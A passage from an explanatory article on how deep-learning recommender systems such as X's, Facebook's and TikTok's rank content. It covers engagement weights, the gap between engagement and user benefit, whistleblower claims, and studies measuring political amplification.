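# Safety of deep-learning recommender systems: harms, evaluation and how they differ from generative models

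## How a deep-learning recommender decides what people see

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular person from a large stock of existing items. Online shops use recommenders to order products, music services to pick the next song, job sites to match vacancies with applicants, and advertising systems to choose which advert fills a space on a page. Most of the public argument is about social media feeds, but these other recommenders work in much the same way. *Recommender Systems* (2026), a position paper from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, distinguishes the recommender system from the algorithms it uses. Each algorithm scores a piece of content, and the system determines what a person sees by combining the results of several algorithms with business considerations, moderation policies and the user's own settings.

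Most large recommenders now rank items with deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes until the function's outputs fit recorded examples. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016), an early and much-cited paper, describes a full-scale system in which one network narrows down the available videos and another ranks those that remain.

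A generative language model is a neural network that writes new text, usually in answer to a request. It writes piece by piece, each time computing the probability of every possible next piece and picking one. A recommender instead selects from items that others have made. The two can share a network design but produce different outputs. The social network X, formerly Twitter, took the design of its current ranking model from Grok-1, a language model that the company xAI had released, according to the documentation of its feed (X, 2026). The ranking model outputs the probabilities that a viewer will like, reply to or report a post.

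The safety of a recommender depends on more than the content of any single item. A recommender can harm the people who use it, for instance by showing a teenager a series of videos about self-harm. It can also harm the people it recommends or passes over, such as a job applicant whose profile reaches no employer, or a musician whose songs get little exposure (how often an item is shown to users, whether or not they act on it). And it can harm society, including people who never open the app, if it changes what a whole electorate reads. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers a similarly broad range of harms. As Bekavac and Mayer (2026) explain in their study of X's code, it requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors, among others, and it lists the design of recommender systems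 as a factor in those risks.

### From hundreds of millions of posts to a few hundred or thousand

X is an unusually well-documented case because the company has published much of its code. It released a first version in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and a large update in September 2025. X released a rewritten system on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online marketing. Bekavac and Mayer traced the 2025 release from end to end, and it is a good example for following a single request.

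When a person opens Twitter's For You feed, they see a mix of posts from accounts they follow and posts from strangers. Scoring every recent post for that viewer with a large neural network would take too much computation, so the system works in stages. Simpler methods first narrow the pool of posts, and the large network scores only those that remain. In its 2023 description of the system, Twitter reported that the whole process ran about 5 billion times a day and finished in under 1.5 seconds on average. Each run still took 220 seconds of processor time, divided among many processors working at once.

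The first stage, candidate retrieval, narrows millions of items to hundreds or a few thousand. In X's 2025 code, it gathers about 1,700 posts. According to X's notes to that release, about half come from accounts the user follows. These are easy to find because the system only has to look up what those accounts posted recently. Posts from other accounts are harder to find, and one component merges about 35 sources of them, many of which rely on embeddings.

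An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a person or an item, arranged so that similar things get similar lists. For SimClusters, one of the embeddings that Twitter described in 2023, an algorithm sorted accounts into about 145,000 communities, ranging from circles of friends to groups of hundreds of millions of users who share an interest such as pop music. A post's list of numbers records how popular the post currently is in each community. If cyclists like a post, its number for the cycling community rises, and the post becomes a candidate to be shown to other people in that community, whether or not they follow its author.

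The numbers in most neural embeddings have no such readable meaning. Training produces them, commonly with a two-tower model, which is also what X's rewritten system uses to find strangers' posts. The "towers" are two neural networks. The user tower takes in a person's details and past behaviour and outputs one embedding, and the item tower does the same for a post. To compare the two, the system multiplies the lists position by position and adds up the results, an operation known as the dot product:

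similarity = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ

Here u is the viewer's embedding and v is the post's. If embeddings had only three numbers, a viewer at (0.8, 0.1, 0.4) and a post at (0.9, 0.0, 0.2) would have a similarity of 0.72 + 0 + 0.08 = 0.80. A second post at (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) would have a similarity of 0.21, so the system would retrieve the first post before it. Real embeddings are longer. The small demonstration model that X published in May 2026 uses 256 numbers. Training usually adjusts both towers so that similarity rises for pairs in which the viewer engaged with the post and falls for other pairs.

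The two-tower design is fast because each tower runs independently. The system can compute the embeddings of all posts in advance, compute the viewer's embedding once per request, and then search for the closest matches. But because the model combines the two embeddings only in a final multiplication, it cannot capture much about how a particular viewer reacts to a specific combination of author, subject and format. The ranking model has to account for those reactions.

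Before ranking, simple rules remove some candidates. X's code drops duplicates, posts the viewer has already seen, and posts older than 48 hours. The age limit is one of the few rules that an outsider can fully determine from the 2025 code, because the number is written in the code itself rather than in a separate setting.

### The score

The ranking model is the neural network that predicts how a user will respond to each candidate, so that the system can order them. Its inputs, according to the eSafety Commissioner, include clicks, likes, viewing time, survey answers, the item's format and topic, profile data such as age and location, the time of day and, in some cases, browsing on other websites. Twitter's 2023 ranking network had about 48 million parameters and used thousands of such features. X says it has since removed every hand-designed feature from the rewritten system, which relies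 mainly on the sequence of items a viewer has liked, replied to or shared.

What comes out is a set of probabilities, one for each kind of engagement. Engagement means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. The default model in the 2025 release predicts 15 kinds. The system then collapses them into one number:

score = w₁ · P(action 1) + w₂ · P(action 2) + … + wₖ · P(action k)

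Each P is the predicted probability that this viewer will take that action on this post. Each w is an engagement weight, which the company sets to determine how much the action counts. Actions that suggest annoyance, such as blocking the author, get negative weights. The same formula can be used outside social media with different actions. A shop can give the most weight to a purchase, a music service to a song played to the end, or a job site to a submitted application. Advertising systems commonly multiply the predicted chance of a click by the advertiser's bid.

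After the sum, X's code adjusts the score. In the 2025 release, a post from an account that the viewer does not follow keeps 0.75 of its score, and so does a reply, so a reply from an unfollowed account keeps 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. These are the defaults in the code, and the live service can override them. The 30 engagement weights in the 2025 code all default to 0.0, which would give every post a score of zero. X did not publish the configuration that held the real values, so an outsider could see which actions the system predicted but not which ones raised a post's score.

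That changed on 13 August 2026, when X published a configuration for the rewritten system that included working weights. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press report, lists them: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing a post by copying its link, and −234 for a report to the moderators. The table applies four of these weights to two hypothetical posts, using invented probabilities.

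| Action | Weight | Chance, post A | Chance, post B | Adds to A | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 5% | 10% | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Report | −234 | 0.002% | 0.002% | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Score | | | | 0.090 | 0.065 |

Post A ranks higher because it is more likely to start a conversation, even though the viewer is half as likely to like it. It would still rank slightly higher if it came from a stranger and lost a quarter of its score (0.068 against 0.065).

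The table also shows that the weights multiply predicted chances for one viewer, not running totals. When the weights came out, many people misread them, dividing 234 by 0.5 and concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a comment to the code a day later to explain the mistake. According to that comment, as Antipov relates it, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a huge weight it would barely affect the score.

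The published weights describe the ranking at one point in time. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who goes through each release, reported that by December 2026 the weight for a like was 0.708 and the weight for tapping "not interested" was −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August. Mick also found at least one switch in the ranking that the public code leaves out. One user's reading of a large codebase is weak evidence, but a system under constant adjustment would be expected to change often.

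### Assembling the feed

A recommender has to adjust the ranking after scoring to produce a usable feed. X's current ranking model scores each post against the viewer's history, without reference to the other candidates. This keeps the scores consistent and lets the system store and reuse them, but ranking by score alone could fill the top of the feed with ten posts by the same author. In the August 2026 configuration, a later step therefore multiplies the scores by a factor that halves with each further post by the same author, to a minimum of 0.25. Another component then reorders posts so that neighbours are less alike. The system also lifts some posts by small accounts to around fifteenth or sixteenth place.

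A second round of filters handles content that breaks or nearly breaks the platform's rules. X labels posts for problems such as spam, malicious links and graphic violence, and a language model produces some of the labels. A label does not always remove a post. For several categories, the author's followers can still see the post, but the recommender stops showing it to people who don't follow the author, who notices only that new readers have stopped arriving.

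In the last step, mixing, the system blends the ranked posts with adverts, suggestions of accounts to follow and other modules. The 2025 code has about twenty such modules, inserted at fixed positions. The viewer sees one column, but its parts come from different systems built for different purposes. An advert in fourth place, for example, is not there because of the score described above.

### Learning from the log

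As the viewer scrolls, the app logs what they do, and the log becomes training data. Each time the app shows a post, it adds roughly one row recording who the viewer was, what they had done before, which post they were shown, and a 1 or a 0 for each possible action. If the viewer liked the post but did not reply, the row has a 1 under "like" and a 0 under "reply". These systems can learn from billions of examples in large part because no person has to label them.

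Training runs through the rows and compares the model's predictions with what people did. The usual measure of error for one action is

loss = −[y · ln(p) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

where p is the predicted probability and y is the 1 or 0 in the log. Suppose the model gave a like a 5% chance. If the viewer did not like the post, the loss is small, about 0.05. If the viewer did, the loss is about 3.0, and the procedure shifts the parameters so that the model would give a higher chance to a similar viewer and post next time. Over enough rows the predictions tend towards the real frequencies: among posts with a predicted 5% chance of a like, about one in twenty gets one. Twitter wrote in 2023 that it trained its ranking network continuously in this way on users' interactions, so a change in behaviour could find its way into the rankings without an engineer touching the code.

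The log leaves out posts that the system never showed, so the model has to estimate reactions to unfamiliar material from reactions to the material that earlier versions of the system selected. The log also records only what viewers did. A click that someone soon regretted looks the same as one they were glad of, unless the company also asks people what they thought, as some do in short surveys.

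## Engagement as a substitute for what users value

Training on the log makes a recommender better at predicting what people will do. Critics argue that this is the wrong target, because people do plenty of things on their phones that they would not choose on reflection. Their argument has four premises:

1. A platform wants to give its users something of value, or to earn money from them, or both.
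2. It cannot observe value directly, but it can record behaviour cheaply.
3. It therefore trains and tunes its recommender on behaviour.
4. People's behaviour departs from what they endorse when they think it over.

If all four are true, a recommender can get better at its task while its users end up worse off, even if nobody at the company intends this.

### What platforms want and what they can measure

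Social media companies rely on advertising revenue, so they gain when people stay longer. But a goal like keeping users entertained does not determine which post to show a particular person next. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) notes that a company needs something more measurable to make that choice. Behaviour is the obvious candidate because data on it is plentiful. Meta writes that Facebook's Feed uses signals such as likes and shares to predict what a user will find most interesting, which treats what people do as evidence of what interests them.

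Direct statements of preference are much rarer than engagement signals. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 specialists, most of them from large platforms. On most of those platforms, at most a few percent of users use the controls that adjust their ranking. A 2022 Facebook analysis found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

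Platforms do not train only on behaviour, though. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the weights in the ranking formula from the company's main goals, such as revenue and the number of people who return each day. Engagement dominates the formula, but most platforms also give substantial weight to quality scores, which push down clickbait and spam, for example. They have a commercial reason to do so, because quality scores can increase use in the long run. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms. After a month these users viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time fell by 0.5% in three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. In both cases, a two-week experiment would have made the worse feed look better.

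### How the less-liked post wins

The choice of weights determines which behaviour stands in for value. According to a file in Twitter's 2023 code release, which Bekavac and Mayer discuss, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. A reply that the post's author then engaged with counted 150 times as much. If a like counts as 1, and likes and replies are the only actions, two posts might score as follows:

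Post A (10% chance of a like, 0.2% chance of a reply): 0.10 × 1 + 0.002 × 27 = 0.154

Post B (4% chance of a like, 1% chance of a reply): 0.04 × 1 + 0.01 × 27 = 0.31

Post B scores twice as high, although the viewer is less than half as likely to like it. With these probabilities, B ranks higher whenever a reply counts more than 7.5 times as much as a like. It would still rank higher at the 10-to-1 ratio in X's August 2026 weights, but only by 0.14 to 0.12.

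A furious reply adds as much to this score as a grateful one, so B could be a request for advice that the viewer is well placed to answer or an insult to people like the viewer. The published weights alone are not enough to determine how often the full formula favours posts that people resent.

### When longer sessions mean less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider a platform that aims only to make its users happy, not to make a profit. They start with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who infers that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl may be doing the guest a disservice, whereas refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been fine.

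Their model splits a user into two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts to the item on the screen. "System 2" looks ahead, and its preferences count as the person's real ones. Four quantities describe a visit:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2.
- W is what the person gives up by viewing one more item instead of doing something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
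- p is the "moreishness" of the content, meaning the probability that an item hooks system 1, so that the person moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop.

A session then has two phases. System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that it is done, but system 1 carries on for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. So:

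expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, system 2 does not start a session, so the session length is zero. The table gives examples using invented values, with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
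| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Even more moreish | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Too moreish | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length would record the same improvement, from five items to six, in the second and third rows, even though the user ends up better off in one and worse off in the other. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, sessions grow longer until the user abruptly quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions gives the user zero benefit.

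Moreish content can also be more enjoyable, in which case engagement is a good guide up to a point. Suppose that v rises with p, from 1.5 at p = 0 to 1.9 at p = 0.5. Over that range, the net benefit rises from 2.5 to 3.5 and sessions lengthen. If v keeps rising at the same rate beyond p = 0.5, the net benefit falls, reaching zero at about p = 0.86, while sessions grow to almost 11 items.

The model shows that engagement can diverge from benefit to users even on a well-meaning platform, but it cannot show how often this happens. It also assumes that the reflective self is the right judge of benefit. Someone who values guilty pleasures would count some of those extra items as a gain. The model partly justifies tracking retention (whether people come back), because in the model people return only if they expect some net benefit. Good retention therefore rules out the worst content, but it does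 not distinguish a feed that is barely worth the time from one that is well worth it.

### Asking people what they want to see

Researchers have to ask users about their preferences to learn how far these differ from their behaviour. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 US Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also fetched the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed, as a chronological feed would have shown. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. For each post, they answered questions about its content, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to be shown posts like it.

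The engagement-based posts were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings typically spread around their average). They were also more partisan and more hostile to participants' political opponents, both by 0.24. Across all posts, participants slightly preferred to see Twitter's engagement-based selection, by 0.06, but among political posts they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18. The gap between what people engage with and what they ask for was therefore mostly limited to political posts, where it was modest.

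Milli and colleagues then simulated an alternative feed. They scored each of the roughly 20 posts a person had rated as 1 for a "yes", 0 for indifference and −1 for a "no", and kept the top ten. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped posts from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile posts reduced this problem, cutting hostility sharply without giving the reader more posts from their own side.

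The simulation could select from only about 20 posts per person, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked half of them. A real platform could search a much larger pool for posts such as civil ones by political opponents. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study covered only one point in time, before anyone had adapted to a different feed.

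*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, by Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), compares X feeds with users' broader values. They surveyed 715 US users in autumn 2024 about values such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed by posts in the users' feeds. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. Among those posts, the ranking favoured values that ran slightly against users' own, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

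The study also suggests that replies are responsible for the mismatch. The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. If X weights replies far above likes, it gives the most weight to the action least correlated with people's values. This part of the evidence is weak because it comes from 961 actions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues did not test whether the replies caused the mismatch. The values in a post are also an imperfect guide to whether someone wants to read it, because a person who cares about nature may want to read about the destruction of a forest.

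Ranking by active engagement also gives more influence to people who engage more. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) had hundreds of participants choose news stories from a ranked list and optionally highlight them. People with more extreme views highlighted more. When the ranking was personalized and gave highlights a large bonus, the stories those people chose rose, and readers with more moderate views clicked on them more often.

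### The case for engagement

People spend more time on engagement-ranked feeds. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% and 10% respectively over three months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The usual ranked feeds also used quality scores, so the difference can't be attributed to engagement prediction alone. But the slight overall preference for Twitter's selection, and the match between people's values and the posts they like, suggest that engagement carries some information about what people value.

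Surveys also have serious weaknesses. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used models that predict how a user would answer a question about a post. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for roughly 4% of the variation. The answers also depend on the wording. Asking whether a post makes *you* angry gives different results from asking whether it would make *people* angry. Posts qualify as "worth your time" so easily that the question barely separates good posts from very good ones. A company can also choose a question because the answers suit it. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

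Surveys have a clear advantage in that a platform can ask a random sample of users, whereas a small, very active minority produces much of the engagement. Even weak predictions of survey answers can be useful. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

*Safe by Default*, from the campaign group People vs Big Tech, goes further and calls for default feeds that use only declared interests and explicit feedback, such as requests for more or less of something. The re-ranking experiment on Twitter suggests that such a feed would be calmer but might also contain fewer posts from the other political side. Most platforms combine behaviour with other signals, and the practical disagreement is over how much weight to give each.

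### Facebook's search for a better measure

In 2018 Facebook tried to solve the problem by changing which kinds of engagement it rewarded. According to CNN Business's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a report on leaked internal documents, people were commenting, liking and resharing less in late 2017. That December the company planned to rebuild its News Feed around a new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which gave points to actions such as likes, comments and replies to event invitations.

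Facebook publicly presented the change as a way to strengthen relationships. Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the ranking would prioritize posts that spark conversations. A follow-up that April, *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing*, described a feed less about "consuming media in isolation". The company may well have wanted both closer relationships and more activity.

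Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what they found meaningful, according to a copy of the CNN report on the website of the local station KEYT. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, so the company adjusted its weights for different relationships. But it still had to give each action a number. According to Nieman Lab (2021), a site that covers journalism, Facebook counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes, on the theory that a reaction meant the post had made a stronger emotional impression.

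By the autumn, publishers had noticed which posts spread on Facebook. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, warned a senior Facebook official that the most divisive material was going viral and that this encouraged publishers to make more of it (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021, *Wall Street Journal*). His example was a BuzzFeed post about things that white people are "guilty of saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals struggled to reach users. In internal memos, Facebook staff warned that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, according to a summary by the News Media Alliance, a trade body for publishers.

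Facebook then removed some of the incentives it had created. Internal research in 2018 linked large numbers of angry reactions to misinformation and toxic posts, and the company cut the weight of that reaction, eventually to zero, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents. Facebook also stopped boosting political and health posts for the further shares they were likely to generate. An undated internal document proposed extending this change to all posts, because the software that identified political posts missed many of them in countries that the company considered at risk. In 2021 Facebook stopped boosting political posts for predicted comments and shares altogether.

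Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that political divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. According to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, Facebook also said that meaningful engagement with friends and family was better for people's well-being than the alternative. Facebook's own tests gave little support for defending the ranking change on those grounds. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. Another test that year found a 0.5% rise in the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction. Neither comparison could detect the effect that worried Peretti, because any angrier posts from publishers would be available to both groups.

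### The 2026 whistleblower claims

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". In March 2026, the BBC published claims centred on such "borderline" posts, based on interviews with more than a dozen whistleblowers and insiders. A Meta engineer said senior management had told him to allow more borderline content into feeds to compete with TikTok, and had given the falling share price as the reason.

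Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, gave the BBC dozens of internal documents. In one study, Meta's own researchers found, as critics argue, that people engage disproportionately with content that outrages them, and that "our algorithms presume that users like that content and want more of it". Another paper found 75% more bullying and harassment in comments on Reels, Instagram's short-video product, than on the main Instagram feed. That comparison does not isolate the effect of ranking, because the two products differ in other ways.

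The claims about TikTok mostly concern moderation. A member of its safety team showed the BBC cases in which politicians' complaints had a higher priority than reports of harm to teenagers. But Ruofan Ding, who worked on the recommender until 2024, described seeing more borderline posts as the company changed the ranking algorithm almost weekly. Ding said engineers paid little attention to what posts contained and relied on the safety teams to remove harmful ones.

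Meta denied that it deliberately amplifies harmful content for financial gain. TikTok called the claims "fabricated" and said that dedicated teams handle child safety cases separately. The documents are good evidence that Meta's researchers had identified the problem, but the alleged order to allow more borderline content rests on testimony. Even so, the OECD's *Whistleblowers Expose Meta and TikTok's AI Algorithms Amplifying Harmful Content*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states as fact that both companies deliberately weakened moderation. In August 2026, Bloomberg reported on confidential TikTok documents. A Hungarian account of that story, PCWPlus' *Addig játszott a TikTok az algoritmusával, amíg tragédia nem lett belőle*, relays the allegation that TikTok knowingly left safety features off for millions of users.

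## Amplification and unequal exposure

Critics often say that recommenders "amplify" divisive or borderline posts. Amplification is the extra exposure an item or author gets from a recommender, relative to a stated baseline:

amplification = (exposure with the recommender ÷ exposure under the baseline) − 1

Amplification of 0% means the recommender makes no difference to exposure, 100% means it doubles exposure, and a negative value means it reduces exposure. The formula requires a baseline, and reasonable baselines can give opposite answers.

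### Amplified compared with what?

Suppose a recommender shows someone 100 posts a day, and 12 of them come from news outlets. The table compares those 12 posts with three baselines, using invented numbers.

| Baseline | News posts per 100 | Amplification of news |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 20 | −40% |
| Random selection from the whole platform | 2 | +500% |
| What the viewer would have chosen unaided | 12 | 0% |

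This recommender cuts a newspaper's exposure by 40% and multiplies the exposure of news by six, so the newspaper and someone who dislikes the press could both make accurate complaints about it.

A chronological feed is a popular baseline because platforms can run one, but it gives more exposure to accounts that post often. When Milli and colleagues compared the two Twitter feeds of the same users, they found that news outlets were much more dominant in the chronological feed, which was also more open to spam. They measured an account's amplification by subtracting its posts in the chronological feeds from its posts in the ranked ones. By that measure, Twitter amplified Elon Musk far more than anyone else. A ratio can rank accounts differently. An account that goes from 20 posts in the chronological feeds to 30 in the ranked ones gains 10 posts, or 50%, while one that goes from 1 to 2 gains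 one post, or 100%.

Random selection gives every post the same chance of being shown, including spam and posts in languages the viewer can't read, so almost anything a person might want to see counts as amplified. The viewer's unaided choice is the baseline closest to what critics have in mind when they accuse a recommender of imposing something on people. But nobody can read millions of posts and pick the best hundred, so researchers have to approximate it with surveys.

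### Twitter's control group

The best-known measurement of political amplification compared Twitter's ranked feed with its chronological one. When Twitter introduced machine-learned ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological feed. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) compared this group, which had nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a random 4% of users who had the ranked feed. From April to mid-August 2020, they counted how many people in each group saw posts from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries. A post counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on screen for half a second.

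Ranking increased the reach of all the major parties, in some cases to more than three times their reach in a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries, the main right-wing party gained more than the main left-wing one. The difference was largest in Canada, where the Conservatives gained 167% and the Liberals 43%, and in the UK, where the Conservatives gained 176% and Labour 112%. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate parties in the same country.

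For individual politicians, however, Huszár and colleagues found no significant link between party and amplification. The two results are compatible because each person counts only once toward a party's reach, however many of its politicians they see. Suppose every politician reaches 10 people in the chronological feed and 20 in the ranked one, an amplification of 100%. If two politicians from party A reach different people in the chronological feed but the same people in the ranked feed, their joint reach stays at 20, and the party's amplification is 0%. If two politicians from party B reach the same people in the chronological feed but different people in the ranked feed, their joint reach rises from 10 to 40, an amplification of 300%.

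The researchers also studied links to US news articles. Right-leaning outlets gained slightly more than left-leaning ones, but the pattern depended on which of two rating services classified the outlets.

Because Twitter assigned the feeds at random, differences between the people in each group cannot explain these results. However, someone with a chronological feed could still see a post because a friend had found it in a ranked feed and shared it, so the study probably underestimates the effect of ranking. The study also does not show why the effect occurred. Ranking may have favoured right-wing parties because users engaged more with their posts, for instance. The results also describe a system from 2020 that X has since rewritten.

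### X during the 2024 election

A chronological feed of followed accounts provides no baseline for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, which made up about half of X's For You feed in 2024. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) built a substitute from sock puppets, which are artificial accounts that researchers run to record recommendations. Their 120 accounts were split into four equal groups, which followed left-leaning media and Democratic politicians, right-leaning media and Republican politicians, a balanced mix, or nobody. They collected 9.79 million posts from the accounts' feeds between 2 October and 19 November 2024. The accounts never clicked, liked or replied, so whom they followed was their only signal of political preference.

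Compared with the balanced accounts, which served as the baseline, left-leaning accounts saw more of left-leaning commentators and less of right-leaning ones. Right-leaning accounts showed the reverse. The average amplification of the favoured authors was 37% in left-leaning feeds and 30% in right-leaning ones. These figures are lower than the plain ratio would give because Ye and colleagues added 1 to both exposures before dividing, to avoid division by zero. For example, an author who appears three times per 1,000 posts in one feed and once in the other has an amplification of 200% by the plain ratio, but 100% by theirs.

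This baseline can detect personalization but not a tilt that affects everyone. If X had promoted one party equally in all feeds, the balanced accounts would have received the extra posts too, and the ratio would not have changed. The accounts that followed nobody provide better evidence about a general tilt. Among the 20 authors they saw most, right-leaning ones received 30% of the exposure and left-leaning ones 13%. Among the top 100, the figures were 31% and 21%. New users therefore saw right-leaning authors more often than left-leaning ones by default. That could be because the system favored right-leaning authors, or because those authors were more active or more popular on X at the time. Testing these explanations would require another baseline, such as a random sample of popular political posts.

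According to Gizmodo, a separate study by Graham and Andrejevic found a sudden rise in engagement with Musk's account and some Republican-leaning accounts around 13 July 2024, the day Musk endorsed Donald Trump. The researchers suggested that X had changed its system. But a gunman shot Trump the same day, which could have drawn more people to Republican accounts without any change to the ranking. Tech Policy Press described the findings as preliminary.

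### TikTok during the 2024 election

On TikTok, the For You feed supplies most of what people watch, so whom they follow matters less. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran sock-puppet accounts on TikTok for 27 weeks up to 11 November 2024. Each week they set up 21 new accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. They used most accounts to watch up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party for a day, then whatever TikTok recommended for six days. They used three language models to classify the videos from their transcripts, which were available for about 23% of the unique videos.

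Republican accounts received about 11.5% more videos that matched their side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side. Most of that difference came from videos attacking the account's own party. Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos 14.2% of the time, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican videos 5.8% of the time. Videos that praised the other party were about equally rare for both, at 2.9% and 2.3%.

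Both sets of accounts followed the same script, so Republican accounts could not have received more matching videos by watching them more eagerly. But TikTok's recommender had learned from real people, so what it shows an artificial account still depends on the preferences of people with similar histories. If real Democrats often watch attacks on their own party to the end, the system may show such videos to any account that looks Democratic.

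The researchers tried to test for this by building 48 simple models that recommended videos in proportion to likes, comments, plays, follower counts and similar measures. None produced a Republican skew as large as the real one. In an earlier version of the study (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*), most of the measures predicted a Democratic skew instead. Likes and plays partly result from TikTok's own recommendations, so if TikTok were promoting Republican videos, these models should have reproduced some of the skew.

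The 2025 version also examined whether Democrats were unusually interested in Republican videos. Republican comments made up 13.4% of comments on Democratic videos, and Democratic comments made up 10.3% of those on Republican videos. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction from one that could explain the skew. But most viewers never comment. Watch time by party for each video would be a much better test, but TikTok does not publish it.

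The training videos may also have contributed to the skew. Eight of the twelve Democratic source accounts belonged to officeholders, whereas the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators. An account that watches independent political commentators may receive more political commentary, whichever party they support. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that only 323 of 567 attempted runs met its quality standard. The same team's earlier audit of YouTube found a left-leaning skew, which makes it less likely that the team's methods always produce a skew in the same direction.

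The TikTok audit is good evidence of a skew in what new partisan accounts saw, but much weaker evidence that TikTok intended it. The audit did not test whether the videos changed anyone's views. A separate experiment, published in *Nature*, examined whether X's feed changed users' views.

### How popular items stay popular

Exposure can be unequal by popularity as well as by politics. A recommender has popularity bias when it gives popular items more exposure than their appeal to viewers would justify. The ranking model in the experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues shows how this can happen even if nobody prefers the popular items.

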